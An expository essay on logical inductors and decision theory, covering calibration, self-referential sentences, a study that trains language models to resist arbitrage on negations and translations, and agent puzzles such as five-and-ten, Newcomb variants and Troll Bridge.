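The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Gaifman showed that this holds if theorems have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B whenever the two exclude each other. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 5 cents each time with no risk. If A and B settled at 0.30 each and "A or B" at 0.70, a trader could wait until the deductive process had shown that A and B exclude each other, then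 buy A and B for 60 cents and sell "A or B" for 70. It would keep the difference, because its holdings and debts cancel out in every remaining world. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms. Sentences that the axioms leave open have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. Abram Demski had already published a method with this property in 2012. Getting the price of every theorem to 1 eventually is simple: price each sentence at 0 until a proof is found, then at 1. The more interesting results are about prices before proofs are found.

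### Theorems ahead of their proofs

A program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For any particular n, running the program proves the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", but the running time may grow so quickly that the proof arrives only on day 2ⁿ. Because each sentence is provable and easy to write down, a theorem called provability induction implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the inductor has learned the pattern by day 30, it gives the 30th sentence a high price about a billion days before the proof arrives.

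The proof of this theorem relies on the patient trader from the last section, which would exploit any market that kept selling such theorems below, say, 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. They imagine him checking so many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims that he comes to trust new ones he cannot prove.

The result also holds at paces other than one sentence a day. The even-numbered sentences are as easy to write down as the whole sequence, so the price of sentence 2n on day n must also approach 1. The same is true for sentence n², or for the sentence numbered by any other polynomial in n.

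With the same program, exactly one of the outputs 0, 1 and 2 is correct on each input, so a trader could profit from prices that don't add up to 1, just as with a sentence and its negation. The sum of the three prices on day n therefore approaches 1 long before anyone can tell which output is right. More generally, prices come to satisfy any linear inequality that holds between the truth values of related sentences, as long as a program can write the inequalities down quickly enough.

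The inductor learns instances in this way, and it may never become sure of the generalisation behind them. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, one such instance is the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. If arithmetic is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to the unrestricted claim that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 forever, because the axioms don't settle it. Someone relying on the inductor could therefore trust arithmetic for any particular calculation and still have a real doubt about arithmetic as a whole.

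### Frequencies and calibration

When a sequence mixes true and false sentences with no usable pattern, the best available price for each sentence is the frequency of truth in the sequence. An example is the sequence of sentences "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if no efficient rule for selecting infinitely many of its sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a group in which the long-run share of true sentences differs from 10%. In that case, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.10. The example assumes that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which is very plausible but unproven.

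If the price kept returning to 0.15, a trader could sell a share each time. It would collect 15 dollars for 100 shares and pay out about 10. To survive runs of bad luck, it would stake only a small fraction of its wealth on each digit and wait for the deductive process to settle one digit before betting on the next. (Once the process reaches a digit, the price of that particular sentence goes to 0 or 1.)

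A similar argument shows that a logical inductor's prices are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. If in the long run only 70% of the sentences priced near 0.80 were true, a trader could sell each of them and gain 10 cents a share on average. So if the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

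The average gap between a logical inductor's prices and the truth need not settle at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned a very distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence 50%. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The reasoner looks badly calibrated both times without having made a mistake. For sequences like this one, the theorem guarantees only that the average gap keeps returning to near zero. The average gap does converge to zero on any selection of sentences spaced so widely that an efficient program can determine whether each one is true before the next is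 due.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can improve its record by assigning 80% to a few statements that are certain to be true. A logical inductor can't do this indefinitely, because traders can use any efficient rule to select sentences, and a trader whose rule picked out the certainties would profit by buying them.

### A sentence about its own price

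The inductor also learns to price sentences about its own prices accurately. Suppose the price of φ today is 0.75, but the sentence "the price of φ today is above 0.70" is priced at only 0.60. An efficient trader may be unable to compute today's prices, but its orders can depend on them. It can therefore buy more shares of the second sentence the further the price of φ is above 0.70, and gain 40 cents on each share once the deductive process has computed the day's prices. So for any efficiently written sequence of such claims, the price of each claim on its day approaches 1 when the claim is true by a clear margin and 0 when it is false by a clear margin.

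Other claims don't fit neatly into either group, such as the last section's sentence χ, which amounts to "the price of χ today is below 0.50". Let χₙ be the version for day n, written using Gödel's technique for self-reference. If the price of χₙ on day n were 0.40 or less infinitely often, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader who bought a share each time would gain at least 60 cents per share. If the price were 0.60 or more infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader who sold a share each time would keep at least 60 cents per share. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 0.50, so the price of χₙ on day n must approach 0.50.

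But 0.50 doesn't look like a stable price, because at exactly 0.50 the sentence is false and a buyer loses 50 cents, while at 0.4999 it is true and the buyer gains about as much. Traders can't exploit this jump, because the continuity requirement lets the market maker find a price in between at which their orders come to almost nothing. If a trader sharpens its formula from one day to the next, the market maker looks for the price on a finer scale. The truth of χₙ ends up depending on decimal places that no efficient trader can use, so to these traders it might as well be the toss of a fair coin.

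The threshold can also be a number other than one half. If it is 0.80, the sentence's price approaches 0.80 and the sentence looks true about 80% of the time. If it looked true 90% of the time, traders would gain by buying it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that "you will give this claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow". Becoming confident in either answer would make that answer wrong, so your belief is pushed so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

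### Trust in later prices

An inductor's current prices also agree with its current expectations of its later prices. If φ costs 0.60 today but current prices imply that it will almost certainly cost 0.90 in a month, a trader can buy now and sell then for a gain of 0.30. Over a sequence of such cases, the current price must approach the current expected value of the later price. Similarly, an ordinary Bayesian reasoner's current probability for a claim equals the expected value of its probability after seeing new evidence.

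A stronger result concerns the probabilities the inductor assigns now, conditional on its own later probabilities. Let L be the sentence "the price of φ next month will be above 0.95". Suppose a share of L costs 40 cents today and a share of "φ and L" costs 20 cents, so the probability of φ given L is only 0.50. A trader can buy one share of "φ and L" for 20 cents and sell 0.95 of a share of L for 38 cents, leaving it 18 cents ahead. If L is false, both positions are worthless and the trader keeps the 18 cents. If L is true, the trader owes 95 cents, but its share of "φ and L" is now equivalent to a share of φ, so it can sell φ for more than 95 cents and use that share to cover the sale. Either way, it gains at least 18 cents. To prevent this, the inductor must eventually set the probability of φ given L to at least about 0.95, even if φ by itself seems unlikely today.

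The exact theorem has a gradual threshold in place of "above 0.95", and it would be false with a sharp one. A counterexample to the sharp version is a sentence that amounts to "my price next month will be below 0.50". Given that its price next month will be 0.50 or more, the sentence is certainly false, so its probability should be 0, not one half. A logical inductor correctly gives the sentence a very low probability conditional on the later price being exactly 0.50, and about one half conditional only on the price being extremely close to 0.50. It trusts its later prices except where self-reference will foreseeably make them unreliable.

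### How slowly the prices must converge

All these theorems are about what happens eventually. A logical inductor can set nonsense prices for any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor, so none of the theorems constrains the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. The algorithm also has no procedure for choosing which questions to work on, so no one can direct it to a question that needs an early answer.

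The criterion itself requires slow convergence in some cases, so the slowness is not just a weakness of the known algorithm. Consider an easily written sequence of false sentences, the nth of which the deductive process refutes only on day 2ⁿ, and assume that the sentences not yet refuted could all be true together, given what the process has listed so far. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0. Suppose it falls as 1/n². A trader who buys one share a day then spends less than 1.65 dollars in total, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645. By day 1,000 the process has refuted only the first nine sentences, so there is a plausible world in which the other 991 shares are worth a dollar each. The trader's losses are bounded but its plausible gains are not, so it exploits the market, even though every share it buys will turn out to be worthless.

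The prices of these falsehoods must therefore fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. A rate of 1/n would be slow enough to defeat this trader. The gaps between 1 and the prices of the corresponding theorems must also have an infinite sum. So the inductor learns the pattern long before the proofs come in, but it can only become confident slowly.

### One method for every deductive process

A reasoner that started with the limiting probabilities and never changed them would do even worse by this standard. It would price every one of those falsehoods at 0 before it was disproved, so the trader would get its shares free. Their plausible value would then grow without limit, which violates the criterion.

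This is an odd result for a standard of good reasoning. One could relax the criterion so that constant, omniscient prices satisfy it. But then anyone who knew in advance what a particular deductive process would prove could write the answers into the prices, and the market would satisfy the relaxed criterion without inferring anything.

One argument from online discussion of logical induction is that the criterion is interesting only in a universal form. In this form, a single method must turn the sentences listed so far into prices and satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. Such a method cannot rely on knowing which sentences will come later, since the same first hundred sentences can continue in many different ways. The algorithm described in the last section satisfies the universal form, because on day n it uses only the sentences listed by day n, and it works for any deductive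 process.

If the argument is right, the choice between the original and relaxed criteria may not matter much. An unpublished proof, most of it found by Sam Eisenstat, reportedly shows that any method satisfying the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original. This account comes from someone's memory of the proof, with a warning that the theorem may have needed further technical assumptions.

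The argument seems right about what the achievement is, but "only" is too strong. The theorems, including those on calibration and self-reference, hold for any market that satisfies the original criterion for a single deductive process, however its prices were produced. Universality makes it reasonable to describe those prices as learned.

### Bounded traders and language models

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) adapts the idea of limited traders to language models. A model's price for a statement is the probability it gives to an affirmative answer when asked whether the statement is true. In training, the traders bet on pairs consisting of either a statement and its negation, or the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The model's exploitability is the profit the traders can guarantee themselves per unit staked.

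The project nearly ended after the first measurement. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to stop if the median profit was below 0.05 in every model, and it was below 0.05 in all four, which ranged from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A closer look at the results showed larger gaps between formats. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a trader could make 0.15 on average by trading on the difference between the two formats.

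Dragonevskiy then trained this model on factual questions with an added penalty for the traders' profits. In two of four runs, the model became coherent by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth, such as 50% for every statement. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements with known answers mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after training on the facts alone. The average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116, and accuracy on new facts was no worse. The accuracy penalty alone explains some of the improvement on negations but none of it between formats. Training a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave similar results. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed, and some of the original 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence came from being almost certain about nearly everything.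 The paper has a single author and has not had outside peer review.

The method tests a fixed, small class of bets for an immediate guaranteed profit, which makes it closer to a classical Dutch book than to the logical induction criterion. It has no growing list of proofs, no requirement to withstand every efficient trader forever, and no theorem about the probabilities the trained model will eventually assign. The runs that ended at 50% show the difference. Giving every statement 50% is safe against bets on a statement and its negation, so Dragonevskiy needed a separate penalty to keep the model informative. A logical inductor could not stay at 50%, because proofs would keep arriving and traders would keep profiting from them.

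### What would follow from a falsehood

Counterpossible questions are about what would follow if something impossible were true. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular. In classical logic, "1 = 2" would be just as correct, because everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to counterpossible questions among the things one might want from a reasoner, but they don't claim that logical inductors provide them.

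The obvious way to put such a question to an inductor is to divide the price of "A and B" by the price of A, which gives the probability of B conditional on A. This works well if the axioms do not refute A, because the prices conditional on A are themselves a logical inductor for the axioms with A added, so every theorem above applies to them. But if the axioms do refute A, adding A makes them inconsistent. Once the deductive process has refuted A, A is true in no remaining plausible world, so no trader can profit by betting against absurd conditional probabilities.

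Suppose the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" has dropped to 0.001. If the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false, and some elliptic curve is not modular" is 0.0009, the conditional probability that some elliptic curve is not modular is 90%. If the second price is instead 0.0001, a difference of only 0.0008, the conditional probability is 10%. The prices of both sentences must go to 0, but none of the theorems about logical inductors fixes the ratio between them along the way. When the price of the condition is exactly 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability of every sentence to 1, simply because this is convenient for their proofs. If "Fermat's last theorem is false" had a price of 0, then "1 = 2" and "1 ≠ 2" would both be certain conditional on it. An agent that knows its own program has the same problem whenever it considers an action that the program, as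 a matter of logic, will not take.

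## Choosing by conditioning on one's own action

If an agent is certain that it will not take an action, EDT cannot assign that action a value, because the conditional probabilities it needs come out as 0/0. Most decision problems avoid this by treating the agent's action as open until it acts. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient agent with access to its own program would always know its action in advance, and that weaker reasoners can sometimes know theirs too.

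Even when an agent assigns a defined value to an action it does not take, that value can be wrong. Nothing corrects the error, because the agent never takes the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. A is the bill it takes, and U is the amount it gets. The universe is a short program that sets U to 10 if A = 10 and to 5 if A = 5, and the agent can read both this program and its own source code. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant work through, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

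One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic and to any stronger system of axioms:

If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P", then they prove P.

Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. As an article in Inference explains, the theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts the axioms believes "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, yet the axioms can prove this only for sentences that they prove anyway.

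The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can check any given proof, so "L is provable" is provable too. These two theorems yield P, so P is provable, and by the premise of Löb's theorem P is true. So if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. Arithmetic therefore proves L, hence that L is provable, and hence P.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent takes the five. So U = 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10 and in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. So if P is provable, then P is true. This reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem P is provable in arithmetic, and the agent finds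 the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but this is true only because the agent rejects the ten. Further thought doesn't help, since the proof contains no mistakes.

The example looks slightly rigged, because this agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A more even-handed agent could look for any proofs about its options, starting with the shortest. It would take the ten, because the universe's program is so simple that the correct values have very short proofs. But spurious proofs can be short too, and replacing the program with an equivalent but convoluted one would lengthen the correct proofs while hardly affecting the spurious ones. The shortest proof would then be spurious.

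In the online discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant 2018), Konstantin Surkov objected that people reason about their own actions and still take the ten. Demski replied that people may well have absurd beliefs about the action they reject. Someone who knows they will take the ten might imagine that they would have to be blind to take the five. This belief does no harm, because the five is the worse bill. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the ten, so it never takes the better bill.

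An agent's uncertainty about what it will do does not reliably solve this problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can run the same argument within that 95%. A small chance of malfunction also does not guarantee that the agent will value its actions sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and knows it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because an agent with damaged circuits would do many other things badly. It may therefore always go left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

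A more promising repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove from the universe's program that if A = 10 then U = 10. Combined with a spurious proof that if A = 10 then U = 0, this proves that A is not 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten and get ten dollars. So the spurious sentence's provability no longer makes it true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take an action, so it never has to apply the rule.

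The agent has to apply the rule to its own choice, and ignoring proofs about that choice isn't enough. Garrabrant illustrates this with two agents that run the same program. Each takes a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and they get nothing unless they take the same one. Each can prove that the other will match it, which makes the ten worth ten dollars. But a Löbian argument may also prove that the other agent takes the five, which makes the ten worth nothing. If an agent takes the five whenever its proofs conflict, both take the five, which completes the Löbian argument.

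### Bets that never come due

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses each day between the five, with utility 0.5, and the ten, with utility 1. On day n, the agent uses a logical inductor's prices to compute the expected utility conditional on each action. It takes the five if the five has the higher expected utility and the ten otherwise. Although logical inductors learn from patterns as well as proofs, the one in this example never learns what the ten is worth.

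Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It places conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false, and pushes the conditional expectation for taking the five to about 0.5 and for taking the ten to about 0. The agent therefore takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were accurate and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may price the ten correctly, but they have too little money to move the market, and they never gain on the rich trader because their bets on the ten are void too. The market is still a logical inductor, and the agent takes the five forever.

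Sam Eisenstat granted in the comments on the post that this example can be fixed. If the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and respected the logical connectives, the easy proof that the ten yields 1 would settle the matter. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions in time and must generalise from experience. Eisenstat defended the use of a rich and perverse trader, which may also seem far-fetched, by arguing that the behaviour of logical inductors is too hard to analyse precisely, so one has to reason about worst cases. He called it a difficult question whether these cases correspond to real problems.

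Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each action has at least a small probability. Eisenstat answered that expecting the agent to take the ten would not be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes it. Benson-Tilsen's proposal in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* has the same difficulty. Its traders receive each possible action as an input and predict what would follow from it, but their wealth depends only on their predictions for the action the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

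### Exploration and two rules of choice

Exploration means taking an action on rare, hard-to-predict occasions to learn its value. If the agent occasionally takes the ten, the rich trader's bets about that action are settled and the trader loses its money. The agent must be unable to foresee these occasions. If it knew that it was not about to explore, it could treat the current decision as a different kind of case, where what it learned by exploring need not apply.

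A logical inductor can supply the necessary unpredictability itself. Let Sₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below ε", where ε is a small number such as 0.02. As with the self-referential sentences in the last section, no efficient trader can tell Sₙ from the toss of a biased coin, and Sₙ is true about 2% of the time. The agent explores on days when Sₙ is true, taking whichever action the inductor prices lowest conditional on exploring. With two actions, the agent takes each on at least about 1% of days in the long run. The price of each action therefore stays above zero, and bets on its consequences continue to be settled.

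On all other days the agent follows a decision rule, and the forum literature on logical inductors has two standard ones. Here Aₙ is the action on day n, Uₙ is the resulting utility, and Eₙ is the expected value computed from that day's prices.

- LIEDT, the evidential rule, chooses the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a).
- LICDT, the causal rule, chooses the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), the expected utility of taking a as an exploration.

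The reasoning behind LICDT resembles the case for randomised trials. If the agent takes an action at random, the action should not correlate with anything except its own effects. So whatever the agent learns from exploration should be about what the action causes.

When the payoff depends only on the action taken, both rules learn to take the best action on all days except those set aside for exploration. This solves the five-and-ten problem, except that the agent will keep taking the five occasionally forever. Garrabrant warns that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and some actions, such as switching itself off, can't be undone. In the 2018 discussion he mentions that agents could explore almost exclusively in simulation if they have a source of randomness and can simulate other ways it might have turned out. But this works only if nothing in their environment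 responds to what they do in those simulated worlds.

### Newcomb's problem and blackmail under the two rules

LIEDT can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although one would expect it to take one box and LICDT to take both. Suppose the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent and fills the opaque box with probability p, the price of "the agent takes one box". The inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices, so it learns that taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. LIEDT therefore takes both boxes. The price p falls to the rate at which the agent takes one box through exploration, and the opaque box is almost always empty.

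The textbook argument that EDT recommends taking one box assumes that the agent's action is evidence about the prediction. Here the agent already has access to everything the prediction depends on, so its action gives it no further evidence. If the predictor instead foresees every action exactly, including exploratory ones, the box is full whenever the agent takes one box and empty whenever it takes both, so LIEDT and LICDT both recommend taking one box.

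In Evidential Blackmail, LICDT recommends paying if the researcher who sends the letter can foresee explorations too, although textbook CDT recommends refusing. The letter arrives only if there is a scandal or the investor will pay, but not both. So whenever the investor gets the letter and explores into paying, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million dollars, and whenever it explores into refusing, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. LICDT bases its recommendation on these occasions. The comparison with a randomised trial fails here because the researcher knew the outcome of the "random" choice before deciding whether to send the letter.

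In both problems, the agent ends up treating a prediction as an effect of its action if the predictor knows more about the action than the agent does, and as fixed otherwise. This suggests that LIEDT and LICDT should generally agree. Both estimate the value of a rarely taken action from explorations, so they can differ only about the agent's usual action, and only if the environment responds differently to deliberate and exploratory choices. There is a precise conjecture that they agree when payoffs depend continuously on the agent's own probabilities, but no published proof.

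The details of exploration can also decide the outcome. A common variant extends the chicken rule to probabilities by making the agent take any action whose price drops below ε. Consider a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, will take that box alone. If the agent kept seeing a full box, its probability of taking only that box on those occasions would approach 1. The price of taking both would then fall below ε, so the rule would make the agent take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. After finitely many rounds, therefore, the agent always finds the large box empty.

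### An agent that knows more than its predictor

"Agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it will forecast. The predictor can still foresee the agent's usual behaviour by reasoning about the agent's program. From the agent's point of view, the forecast is already known, and taking the second box as well adds $1,000 whatever the forecast is.

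An agent that learns by exploring reaches the same conclusion from experience, as *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains. Suppose the agent usually takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 a round. The predictor is too weak to foresee the explorations, so when the agent explores by taking both boxes, the opaque box is still full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The agent learns that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it does so more often. The predictor can foresee this change in habits and begins to leave the opaque box empty. Eventually the agent takes both boxes almost every time and gets $1,000.

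Further exploration now confirms the new habit of taking both boxes, because taking one box when the forecast was for both yields nothing. At each stage the agent correctly compares two actions under the same forecast, so it never compares the habit of taking one box with the habit of taking both, even though the first earns $999,000 more per round.

In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. The applicant might gain by stealing on a rare, random impulse, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but wouldn't be hired if they stole habitually. Learning from such random exploration would therefore make the applicant greatly overestimate the value of stealing. Garrabrant notes that the same error leads an agent that learns this way to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful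 opponent that tries to imitate it.

*Predictable Exploration* points out that if the inductor can predict an exploration, it can also predict which action the agent will take, which makes its conditional expectations for the other actions unreliable. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* suggests letting an early stage of the inductor decide when to explore, so that a predictor weaker than the agent could still predict the explorations. Asymptotic decision theory, which compares whole strategies within models of the environment, does take one box in this problem.

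Some doubt that taking both boxes is a mistake. If the predictor learns from the agent's record, a patient agent can discover that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled. But if the predictor only reads the agent's program, they argue, there may be nothing for the agent to learn. The reply is that if the predictor studies the program before the first round, an agent disposed to take one box would get the million immediately, so even a very impatient agent would have reason to want that disposition. This seems right about which disposition earns more, but it leaves open how an agent could learn this from its own experience.

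### What trial and error can converge to

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove similar results for much simpler learners that do no logical reasoning. These value-based learners estimate the average reward for each action in each situation, update the estimates after every trial, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

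Their main theorem concerns environments in which rewards can depend on the learner's policy (its probability for each action in each situation) as well as its action. The theorem assumes that the probability that the learner chooses an action with nearly the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. Then any policy to which the learner converges is ratifiable, which means that every action it uses has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. If the limiting policy kept using a worse action, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from that policy.

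In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees only the probability p with which the learner takes one box, and it fills the opaque box with that probability. The full box is worth 10 and the second box adds 5. Taking one box yields 10p on average and taking both yields 10p + 5, so taking both is better for every p. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both, which earns 5. But the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when p = 1. The best policy is therefore to always take one box, which earns 10, but a learner that meets the theorem's assumptions cannot converge to it.

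Bell and colleagues show that the standard methods Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA satisfy the assumption about estimates if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and it adjusts its estimates at suitable rates. Without continued exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions the policy uses be equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, so a learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box.

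The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner converges. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, hoping to avoid Death, who foresees the traveller's probabilities and goes to each city with the same probability. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours the city with the higher estimated value cannot settle on an even split, so its policy never converges. Learning works well in other cases. Some value-based learners find the optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

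Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the practical problem. If a car in a trial chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which, the results may favour careful driving. But once self-driving cars are common and known to be timid, other drivers cut them off more often. The trial can therefore overstate the value of careful driving as a known policy.

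### Troll Bridge

An agent can cross a bridge and get a utility of 10, or stay on its side and get 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Demski presents this scenario in *Troll Bridge* and credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat. The scenario is a problem for agents that use the chicken rule or explore.

In the simplest version, the agent looks for proofs of what utility each action implies, and takes the action with the highest proven utility. It stays if it can't prove that crossing gives more than 0. The agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The argument is as follows.

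1. Suppose that C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Staying provably yields 0, so the agent would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing yields 10.
4. The utility can't be both −10 and 10, so from this proof and C together, arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross. But arithmetic can also verify that the agent found a proof that crossing yields 10, and so prove that it does cross. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
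5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that, if C is provable, crossing leads to −10. In other words, if C is provable, then C.
7. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent finds the proof and stays. Demski's original argument applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, but putting the assumptions in the order above removes the problem.

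The chicken rule prevented the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem because the true value of taking the ten also had an easy proof. Here, to prove that crossing yields 10, the agent would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents alongside Löb's theorem, rules this out unless arithmetic is inconsistent. The same result follows from Löb's theorem, because if arithmetic could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", it would also prove 1 = 2.

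Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs has to stay, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its reasoning because the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it ought to be unsure. He traces this certainty to an evidential way of thinking, in which the agent evaluates an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows, as though it had observed this, and seeing what follows.

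A version with probabilities leads to a decision that is harder to defend. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its axioms refute. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and it stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

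Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. Its expected utility for crossing, if defined, is −10, which is worse than staying. So it can have crossed only because it assigned crossing probability 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of C, so the agent is certain that crossing leads to −10. If it could instead assign a 1% chance to its logic being faulty, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Because the agent is certain of the explosion, it would refuse to cross even if the loss were only a millionth of a unit.

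Trying the bridge to see what happens may not help the agent. In the version for exploring agents, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an exploration, and a similar Löbian proof works. According to Demski, an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it found the proof and stopped. He omits the details of this case, and at least one later commentator doubted the argument, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money favoured crossing.

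A learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this problem. It may never learn to cross if it tries the bridge only when exploring, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses and keeps crossing.

### Is the agent's reasoning mistaken?

Several readers defended the agent. One argued that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so on this argument the agent is right to expect an explosion. Demski replied with a chess analogy in which a player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. It would be perverse for the player to reject the move on the grounds that only bad players endanger their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

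The other side replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly take a dumb-looking move as a warning about later moves. Demski conceded this and maintained only that the inference is circular if the move looks dumb solely because of the later mistakes it is supposed to predict. He also allowed that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sensibly, because it can never prove the bridge safe and so has an independent reason not to cross. The agent with probabilities has no such reason and could take a calculated risk, which makes the probabilistic version the stronger case against conditioning on one's own action.

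Another reader proposed that an onlooker would be right to conclude C, but the agent would not. Someone who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross could rightly infer that its logic had failed. The agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only the effects of crossing. Demski agreed and said that this was the problem he was pointing at. It is hard to define those effects for an agent that evaluates an action only by working out what follows from it.

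Some objections were about the agent's design. If the agent crossed by default when it found no useful proofs, the argument as stated would fail, but Demski suggested changing the troll's rule so that crossing by default also counted as a dumb reason. An agent that is uncertain about logic may cross for a while, but if it respects proofs, it becomes certain of C once it finds the proof. An agent with limited time to search for proofs is not automatically safe either, because Löb's theorem has a version for bounded searches, although a particular search may not find the right proof.

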